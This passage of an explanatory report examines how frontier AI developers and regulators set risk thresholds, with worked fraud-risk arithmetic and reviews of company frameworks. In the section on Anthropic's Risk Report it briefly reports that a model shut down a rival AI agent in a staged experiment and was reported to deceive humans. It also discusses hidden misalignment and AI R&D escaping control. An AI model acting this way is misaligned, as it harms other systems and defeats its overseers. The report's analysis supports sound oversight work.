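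A decision about release is more demanding. Rough numbers can settle it when the whole plausible range lies on one side of the threshold. In the fraud example the range spans the threshold, and a company that reported only "$17 million" would make a close and uncertain case look like a clear pass. The authority should see the range, the assumptions about how the quantities are correlated, and the considerations left out.

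## How frontier AI developers set and apply their own thresholds

In the fraud example, a public authority limited acceptable additional losses to $25 million a year. No authority has published such a limit for frontier AI. Developers set their own thresholds, test their own models against them and decide what to do when a model crosses one.

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments announced that they would define intolerable risk, and 16 AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies could base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use the model.

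Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and most relied on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a known biological weapon, that requires extra safeguards once a model has it. These thresholds are attractive because a company can test a model's abilities before release. But to estimate the risk, the company would also need to know how many people want to misuse the model and how well their targets can defend themselves.

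A company can set a capability threshold without stating how much harm it is prepared to accept. Two companies could therefore adopt the same threshold even if one would tolerate ten times as much risk as the other, and readers of their policies could not tell.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* that companies should first decide how much risk is too much. For example, a company might limit how many percentage points its model may add to the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Koessler and colleagues consider this more principled than starting from capabilities, but accept that risk estimates are not yet reliable enough to decide a release directly. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability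 thresholds to make decisions.

The fraud example shows how this could work. With the AI model, 1,200 fraudsters each make 3,000 attempts a year and gain $5,000 per success, so the losses are $18 billion multiplied by the success rate. Fraud already cost $10 million without the model, and the authority allows another $25 million. The highest acceptable success rate is therefore

$35 million ÷ $18 billion ≈ 0.194%.

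The company can test this by having volunteers attempt mock frauds with the model's help. If more than 0.194% of the attempts succeed, the model has crossed the capability threshold.

The result is only as reliable as the risk model used to calculate it. If the AI model attracted 1,500 fraudsters, the limit would fall from 0.194% to about 0.156%. A company might not notice that its test was out of date if its policy gave only the percentage, but it could see this if the policy also included the $25 million figure.

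The inputs to a risk calculation for an engineered pandemic would be little better than guesses, but a company that skips the calculation still has to guess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a company without an explicit limit sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, which makes the limit harder to examine. An explicit limit also makes it obvious when a company later relaxes it.

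Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, since developers have a financial interest in lax ones.

### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines capabilities and risk in a similar way. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, such as help with cyber attacks or a loss of human control.

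For each of the main systemic risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It can also add estimates of risk. It must then justify how it uses the tiers to judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and it may proceed with the model only if they all are.

The signatory also has to include a safety margin. The margin must allow for the chance that the model will become more capable after the assessment, that the tests did not bring out its full abilities, or that the safeguards will work less well than expected. Suppose that mock frauds reveal only three quarters of the success rate that real criminals would achieve. The limit on the measured rate then becomes

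0.194% × 0.75 ≈ 0.146%.

If the AI model in the example scored 0.15% in the test, it would pass without the margin and fail with it.

The code does not specify the size of the margin or the acceptable level of risk, so the developer proposes both. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that break their obligations under the AI Act. A developer therefore has to defend its criteria to a regulator.

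California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a commitment to do whatever the company considers appropriate is hard to violate.

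### How three companies word the limit

The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a much looser version 3.0 in early 2026 and has since updated some of its thresholds.

| Developer | What triggers extra safeguards | Condition for release |
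|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, or "Critical" capability, which could open unprecedented ones | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At "Critical", they must also do so during development |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | For misuse risks, an internal governance body judges that the risk is down to an acceptable level |
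| Anthropic | Thresholds for abilities such as automating AI research or helping to develop novel biological and chemical weapons | No fixed stopping point. The company publishes regular reports arguing how much risk remains, and senior leaders review major advances |

OpenAI comes closest to setting a numerical threshold. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition specifies severity but not probability, and a risk threshold needs both. The bar is also high enough to exclude the additional $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues estimated would result from unrestricted access to Mythos Preview.

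Google DeepMind's use of "acceptable" has the same weakness as the EU AI Act's phrase "judged to be acceptable", because the company that wants to release the model also decides what "acceptable" means.

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He argues that if the industry-wide measures are necessary to keep people safe, then a leading developer that does less is by its own account not doing enough. Nathan Calvin, another critic, objects that the company abandoned its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was under control.

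Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility in a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He also argued that a company has far more influence on its rivals' safety practices if it stays at the frontier. As evidence that Anthropic makes real sacrifices, he said it had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protection against cyber attacks. This is a good example of a developer holding back a model because of its risk, but Amodei did not mention a written threshold, so such decisions may have little to do with one.

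Some companies also measure risk against what their competitors have already released. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The reasoning makes some sense, since withholding a model prevents little harm if criminals can use an equivalent one. But small increases accumulate. If each of ten releases may add 10% to the risk that already exists, the total can rise to

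1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times its original level without any company breaking its rule.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's December 2025 assessment, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria covering how each company promised to identify, analyse and reduce risks, and to organise its decisions. Each of the 780 scores came with reasons, quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement, so a company that disagreed could point to the exact mistake.

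Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the gap was not due to unsolved science.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The researchers found no evidence that one company had consulted the public. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto a release. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

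SaferAI based its scoring criteria on a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also helped write the assessment, so a company that rejects that framework will give its grade little weight. The researchers scored what companies had written rather than what they did, so a careful company with a short policy could score badly. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy earlier than 3.0.

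However, one insider's account supports the general picture. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, resigned in 2026. He wrote in his resignation essay that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. thezvi quotes the essay in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct".

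### Several risks and one decision

A model can stay within the threshold for each kind of risk and still be too dangerous as a whole, like the car with ten hazards. Anthropic's August 2026 report on its models assessed four kinds of threat and rated none of them above "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Suppose, purely for illustration, that "low" meant at most a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the four threats were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as

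1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

Threats from the same AI model are unlikely to be independent. For example, a model that speeds up AI research might also help produce a successor that is harder to control, so an accurate estimate of one threat would depend on the other. And if a company rates threats only in words, nobody can calculate whether four ratings of "low" add up to a total risk that society would accept.

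Ziosi and colleagues (2026) separate two stages of risk evaluation, deciding whether a risk is acceptable and deciding whether to deploy, and identify open problems in each. Under the established standards they follow, an organisation sets its criteria at the planning stage, before it has analysed any risk. A developer that has set a criterion for each risk but none for total risk will have to set one after seeing the results, when the model is already finished and ready for release.

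The European code requires a judgement about overall risk but leaves the method to the developer. A developer might rely on the judgement of senior staff, as Waymo does, but outsiders then have to trust those staff.

### Safety cases that begin too late

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the safety cases that researchers have proposed for frontier AI with those in older industries. Engineers normally start a safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is taken out of service. But much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI concentrates on deployment, when the developer argues that tests have not revealed dangerous behaviour.

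Feakins and colleagues compare this with an aircraft engine. Passengers can trust an engine because its makers reduced the danger at each step of the design. Test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. For an AI model, the earlier steps could include changing the training data or methods to limit dangerous abilities, or not building models whose reasoning nobody can follow. A developer that starts its safety case after finishing the model has already made most of those choices.

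Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the arguments. In one proposed safety case, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyber attack rests directly on test evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is sufficient. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already made.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their effect on people's thinking, and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the criticism for safety cases done well, but less well for one that a company writes in the last weeks before a launch.

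### A sound conclusion and a weak argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a developer argues that risk is low. One section covers misalignment, in which an AI model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument consists of qualitative claims, such as that models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low", partly because of how its models behaved in tests. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that the model Mythos 5 shut down a rival AI agent in a staged experiment.

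METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made the models trustworthy. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

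Some invented numbers show why the reason matters. A catastrophe requires a seriously misaligned model that is capable of causing one, and safeguards that fail to stop it. Suppose that a company and a reviewer estimate these chances as follows:

| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is seriously misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| Such a model could cause a catastrophe | 5% | 0.2% |
| The safeguards fail | 20% | 50% |
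| Risk of catastrophe | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

The company and the reviewer estimate the same risk, so either set of figures would justify releasing this model if the threshold were 1 in 1,000. Suppose the next model is so capable that both put the figure in the second row at 20%. The company's estimate rises to 1 in 1,250, so the model still passes, but the reviewer's rises to 1 in 50, which is above the threshold.

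A weak argument that did no harm for one release can therefore do a great deal of harm if the company reuses it for the next. Anthropic could fairly reply that a release decision concerns a particular model, and that METR agreed with its conclusion about the models in question. But a company also has to know when its conclusion will stop being true, and it cannot learn this from a method that might miss a higher risk.

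Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The veto casts less doubt on this review, which was critical, than it would on a favourable one, because Anthropic could have blocked a critical review and readers might never have known.

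### When a capability is hard to measure

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's argument about another danger, that AI models might take over research and development and speed it up beyond anyone's control. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

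Companies chose capability thresholds because abilities are easier to measure than risks, but that advantage shrank as Anthropic's best tests of research tasks became so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's team members disagreed on some points, and much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

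METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This reason has some merit, since faster competitors could add to the danger, but readers cannot check the removed evidence and have to rely on METR's word.

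METR accepts no payment for these reviews, but the companies give it access and free use of their models. In early 2026 it also ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. But such access still depends on company policy, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. Because a company can withdraw it, even honest reviewers have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

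Most testing is still done by the developers' own staff, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

### The American government's tests

The US federal government also examines some models before release, under a voluntary framework that President Trump called for in a June 2026 executive order. Developers can give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before launch, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

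The government has nevertheless stopped releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, concluded that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

The criteria remain secret. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials may have good reasons to keep particular tests confidential, since publishing a list of dangerous questions would help attackers, as well as developers that wanted to train their models to pass. Those reasons do not apply to the level of risk the government considers too high. Unless that level is published, developers cannot predict whether their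 models will pass, and the public cannot tell whether the government's threshold is any stricter than the companies' own.
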